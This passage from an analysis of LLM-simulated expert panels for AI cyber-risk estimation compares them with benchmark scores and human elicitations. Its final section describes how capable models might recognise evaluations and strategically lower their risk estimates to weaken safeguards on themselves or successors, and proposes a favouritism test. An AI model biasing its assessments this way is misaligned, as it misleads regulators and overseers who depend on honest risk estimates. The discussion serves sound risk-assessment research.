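The panels clearly did better than the simple guess. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, did about as well as the panels, but Llama 4 Maverick had an average error of 10.8 points on Cybench.

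Differences between BountyBench's three kinds of task inflate the panels' correlations on that benchmark. The systems scored between 0% and 12.5% at finding flaws but between 25% and 90% at repairing them, so knowing only the average for each kind of task already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

A reliable estimator should also get worse when it loses relevant information. When Lorenz and Fritz removed all names and descriptions, leaving only the numbers, the correlations fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Someone who always guessed the average of the remaining scores would also produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average, so the negative figures don't mean that the panels had the ranking backwards.

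Most of the accuracy returned once the panels had the names of the AI systems. Descriptions of the benchmark alone hardly helped. The panels therefore relied mainly on knowing which AI systems are stronger, and they could be wrong about that. In an example the paper gives of well-informed reasoning, a panelist puts GPT-4o at about 30% because it is "clearly stronger than o3-mini", which scored 22.5%. The other scores in the example suggest that the benchmark is Cybench, where GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks.

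Predicting a missing score is much easier than estimating a real-world harm. For Cybench, the panel saw 19 scores on the same test, and most hidden scores fell between two of them. The hospital question has no comparable set of known success rates, and its answer also depends on how criminals choose targets and how staff respond, which benchmark scores don't measure. On CyberGym, the panel's estimates were most miscalibrated when the hidden system had outperformed every system the panel had seen. Estimates for future AI systems usually need this kind of extrapolation.

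The panels' ranges were less reliable than their best guesses. The ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as calibrated intervals. An analyst who used them as 90% ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation would probably get a distribution of losses that was much too narrow.

These tests used a single round of private estimates. They therefore provide no evidence on whether the mediator and the second round improve accuracy.

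### Agreement with three human studies

For latent quantities, human experts are the best available comparison. Lorenz and Fritz reran SaferAI's two cyber elicitations and a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, this time with both rounds.

In SaferAI's pilot, estimates from GPT-5.1's panel differed from those of the higher human group by an average of 5.0 percentage points. The two human groups were 16.6 points apart, so the panel was at least 11.6 points from the lower group. Opus 4.1's estimates were 12.8 points from the higher group's. Both models gave 51% to 61% for an exercise that human experts had considered more tedious than difficult, while the humans gave 30% to 39%.

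In the larger SaferAI study, the simulated panels stayed close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts. The table shows the median answers for an AI system that can solve the hardest exercise. The last row is the product of the two above it.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
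| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

All else equal, using Opus 4.1's counts instead of GPT-5.1's would make a risk model's expected loss 19 times as high. The panels' written reasons don't explain the gap. Both mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market, but they differed on how much those limits would hold the numbers down.

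The paper concludes from the sea-level study that the models track human medians over short horizons and diverge over long ones, but this overstates the short-term agreement. For strong warming, both models' estimates of the rise by 2050 were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, GPT-5.1's estimate was still near half the human median, while Opus 4.1's roughly matched it, so the two models differed by a factor of 2.6.

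### The ransom question

One disagreement came from the wording of the SaferAI worksheet, which stated that 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000 among those who pay. Respondents then had to estimate the average ransom from a successful attack. The human experts gave the amount paid by victims who pay. Four of the five panelists in each simulated panel started from the average over all victims, which is 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000.

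Both simulated panels put the ransom with AI help far below the baseline of $550,000, which was a warning sign. Lorenz and Fritz then read the reasoning traces, the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer, and found the multiplication. With Opus 4.1, the multiplication appeared only in the traces. Its written reasons mentioned just "modest increases", so an analyst who had saved only those reasons would not have found the cause.

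The mediator's summary led one Opus 4.1 panelist that had read the question correctly to move towards the majority, which had misread it. The panelist had started from the intended $550,000 and answered $575,000. After the summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, the panelist lowered its answer to $275,000. In the Great Barrier Reef study, discussion had the opposite effect, correcting an outlier who had misread a question.

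Lorenz and Fritz reran the question, this time stating explicitly that the victim pays. Every panelist's first answer for the least capable AI system was then within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's medians stayed within 6% of the human medians at every capability level, while Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human median for the most capable system.

The rerun shows an advantage of a cheap language-model panel, since reconvening nine experts over one sentence would be hard to justify. It is weaker evidence of accuracy because the organisers changed the question after seeing the human answers. The right figure for a risk model depends on the model's other steps. If the model already has a step for whether the victim pays, using $165,000 counts the 30% payment rate twice and understates the loss by a factor of 3.3.

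### Five personas and one model

A human panel is useful partly because its members make different mistakes. The answers to the ransom question suggest that simulated panelists often make the same mistake. Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the simulated panelists' answers differed in the larger SaferAI study.

| Difference in estimates | First round | After the mediator's summary |
|---|---|---|
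| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

The discussion almost eliminated the differences between personas but barely changed those between models. In a rerun of the pilot, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas moved the results by only 2 to 3 points.

A final spread of half a point is a very poor measure of how uncertain the answer is. If the five panelists' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the panel would provide only as much information as 1.2 independent experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and from disagreement between base models. An organiser who wants variety should also spend money on several base models before adding personas.

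### SaferAI's simulated experts

SaferAI used simulated experts for eight of its nine cyber models, so their comparison with human experts on the ninth matters. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas and used a single round because further rounds had not noticeably improved the estimates. A cybersecurity expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of counts and amounts were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If two quantities are 70% too low and six probabilities are each 6% too low, the total is about one sixteenth of what it should be (0.3² × 0.94⁶ ≈ 0.06). In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more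 than ten times the simulated one.

The human figure may be too high, since a few very high answers can pull up a mean. But the risk totals for the other eight scenarios may well be too low, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. They can't just multiply those totals by a correction factor, because estimates vary by model. On the same extortion scenario, Sonnet 4.5 tended to give lower counts than the humans, while Lorenz and Fritz got much higher ones from Opus 4.1, an earlier model from the same company.

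The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. The human experts' uncertainty about the total risk grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen such a system in use. The simulated experts' uncertainty showed no such pattern and was lowest for the AI systems of the time.

The simulated experts were also inconsistent, sometimes estimating less uplift for a harder exercise even though an AI system that can solve it can also solve the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant each exercise was to the attack, or that their difficulty ranking may be wrong. A program could easily flag these reversals, but somebody would still have to decide which answer to change.

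### Weighting several models by their record

If the choice of base model matters most, an organiser could use several models and give more weight to those with better records. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's performance weights to do this. Their seed questions came from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. Each model assigned probabilities to the possible answers. Its average logarithmic score on a fifth of the questions in a subject determined its weight for the rest.

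The weighting formula was simpler and gentler than the one in Cooke's classical model, where a poor calibration score can reduce an expert's weight almost to zero. Each language model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, which equals e raised to its average logarithmic score. If that mean is 0.8 for one model and 0.4 for another, their weights are two thirds and one third.

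The table shows the results for seven models on MMLU-Pro. A confident error is a wrong answer with a probability above 70%.

| Method | Correct answers | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 88.0% | 3.3% |
| Equal weights | 83.8% | 1.8% |
| Performance weights | 87.8% | 1.8% |

Performance weights kept the low rate of confident errors that averaging produces and recovered nearly all the accuracy lost with equal weights. They helped most when some panelists performed very badly. In one test, Zheng and Zhang combined three real models with five artificial experts that gave confidently wrong answers about economics. The panel answered 67% of the economics questions correctly with equal weights and 89% with performance weights.

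The rate of confident errors on MMLU-Pro ranged from 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 21.7% for GPT-5.4, which is a good reason to test a model before using it as an expert. But both tests were public before these models came out, so the training data may have included some of the answers. Multiple-choice questions also don't show whether a model can judge how many criminal groups will adopt a new tool. Even good seed questions on the right subject can't correct a mistake that every model makes, since performance weights only shift influence between panelists.

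Seed questions about hidden benchmark scores, like those in Lorenz and Fritz's test, would be more relevant to cyber risk. Questions about Cybench scores would have shown that Llama 4 Maverick was a weak panelist, but would not have separated GPT-5.1 from Opus 4.1. Those two models' average errors on Cybench differed by less than half a point, while their estimates of the number of criminal groups differed by a factor of more than six.

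### Models as curators

Language models can also extract facts from reports, sort them into categories and revise old entries. King warns that AI systems for science could "automate error", and extraction errors could make this a serious problem for a knowledge base. In the audit study by Lin and colleagues, 69% of the facts that GPT-4.1 extracted did not match the answer key, which may have been incomplete, and the facts that did match covered only about 15% of the key. Newer models may do better than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025, but curators would need to test them on their own documents to find out.

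With an error rate that high, automation may save nothing. Suppose entering a fact by hand costs $4, extracting one automatically costs 27 cents, and having a person check an extracted fact costs $1. If 31% of the extracted facts are correct, the curator has to extract and check about 3.2 facts for each correct one, at a cost of about $4.10. If 90% are correct, the cost falls to about $1.40.

Using a language model to sort reports creates a different problem when a category is rare, because a small change in the model's error rate can look like a trend. Suppose 50 of 1,000 crime reports really involve AI. A model that recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others produces a list of about 93 reports, 48 of which don't involve AI. If next year's reports have the same mix but the new version of the model wrongly flags only 2%, the list shrinks to 64. The database would then show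 AI-related crime falling by almost a third when only the model had changed. Curators can avoid this by running the new version on the old reports before they compare the years.

Using a language model to sort experts' reasoning is very cheap. Lorenz and Fritz had GPT-5.5 label the reasoning in 1,862 written explanations from human and simulated experts for $11.81, or about 0.6 cents each. The labels explained less than 2% of the variation in estimated uplift beyond what the panel and the question already explained. The reasons may have had little connection with the estimates, or wrong labels may have hidden a connection. Lorenz and Fritz don't report how often the labels were wrong, so it is hard to tell which.

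Language models seem to be least reliable on relations between things. These include the causal links that a risk model needs most, such as the one between working backups and a lower chance of payment. In Lin and colleagues' study, the two judging models agreed much less on relations than on the names of people and places.

Lorenz and Fritz also tried updating an old assessment by giving GPT-5.1's sea-level panel observations from after 2018. The panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%. For strong warming, the estimate for 2300 dropped from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. The new observations covered only three to six years and differed from the earlier trend by 0.1 or 0.2 mm per ice sheet, which was within the margin of error. Some reduction may be reasonable if the panel had expected melting to speed up by then, but cutting a forecast for 2300 by a fifth is a large change to base on so little data. The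 experiment shows that a simulated panel responds to new evidence, but not that it responds by the right amount, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that it does.

### Cheap renewal and contaminated training data

A test loses its value if the answers were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Cybench's first results were published before the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so Lorenz and Fritz prompted both models for those scores without showing them any others. The average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, compared with 20.0 for guessing the average score, so GPT-5.1 had memorised almost nothing useful and Opus 4.1 perhaps a little. In the main test, the models' errors were slightly higher on scores published after their cutoffs, at 5.3 and 6.7 points respectively, but the difference could be due to chance. Memorisation therefore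 probably explains little of the models' accuracy on Cybench.

Contamination is harder to rule out when the comparison is with human experts. The sea-level study came out in 2019, so the models may have trained on its results. The two SaferAI studies are recent enough to avoid that problem, but the models and the human experts may have learned from the same industry reports. If those reports exaggerate how often victims pay, both panels will too, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The problem could grow if curators add simulated estimates to public knowledge bases, because later models may train on them and then appear to confirm them independently.

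*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 specialists. Some of them doubted simulated experts but still wanted them tested. The paper cites Selby and colleagues, who found that language models' estimates were biased towards well-documented contexts and inconsistent across models. On the hospital question, a simulated panel might therefore do better for a large American hospital than for a small clinic in a country where attacks seldom make the news.

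Simulated panels are still attractive for renewal because of their price, provided that people concentrate on the values where models do worst, which are counts and amounts of money. These make up four of the ten quantities in SaferAI's extortion scenario (groups, attempts, ransoms and recovery costs), or 20 of the 50 values across five capability levels. If models from several developers estimated the other 30, each human expert would need about 7 hours at the pilot's pace instead of 14.5. The organisers could also have the experts answer a few of those 30 without seeing the simulated answers, to check whether the models had all made the same mistake.

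Policymakers may also prefer such a mixture because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, human expert judgement has an institutional legitimacy that a simulated panel may lack, even if the panel is more accurate. A company that challenges a regulator's decision can question a human expert about her reasons. It can also inspect a model's written reasons, but these may omit the step that determined the number, as in the Opus 4.1 panel's answers on ransoms.

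### When a model assesses its own kind

Jackson and colleagues also describe a circularity that human panels don't have, because the risk and the tool for estimating it come from the same technology. If language models generally underestimate what AI systems can do in long, complicated attacks, a simulated panel would underestimate the uplift, and a second panel built on another model would agree with it.

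They add that more capable models may be better at recognising when they are being evaluated, and could then bias their answers strategically. A low risk estimate might lead to weaker safeguards on the model that produced it or on its successors. Developers have a similar conflict of interest. A developer could train a model to describe its products as safe, perhaps without intending to affect risk estimates, and then use that model to estimate the products' risk.

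An organiser can test for simple favouritism by comparing a model's errors in predicting hidden scores for its own developer's systems with its errors for competitors' systems. The test isn't very sensitive. With ten systems of each kind and typical errors of 6 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 6 × √(2/10), or 2.7 points, so a bias of less than about 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Hidden scores also wouldn't reveal whether a model understates the harm its successors might do, which it could do even if it predicted its own developer's test scores without bias.
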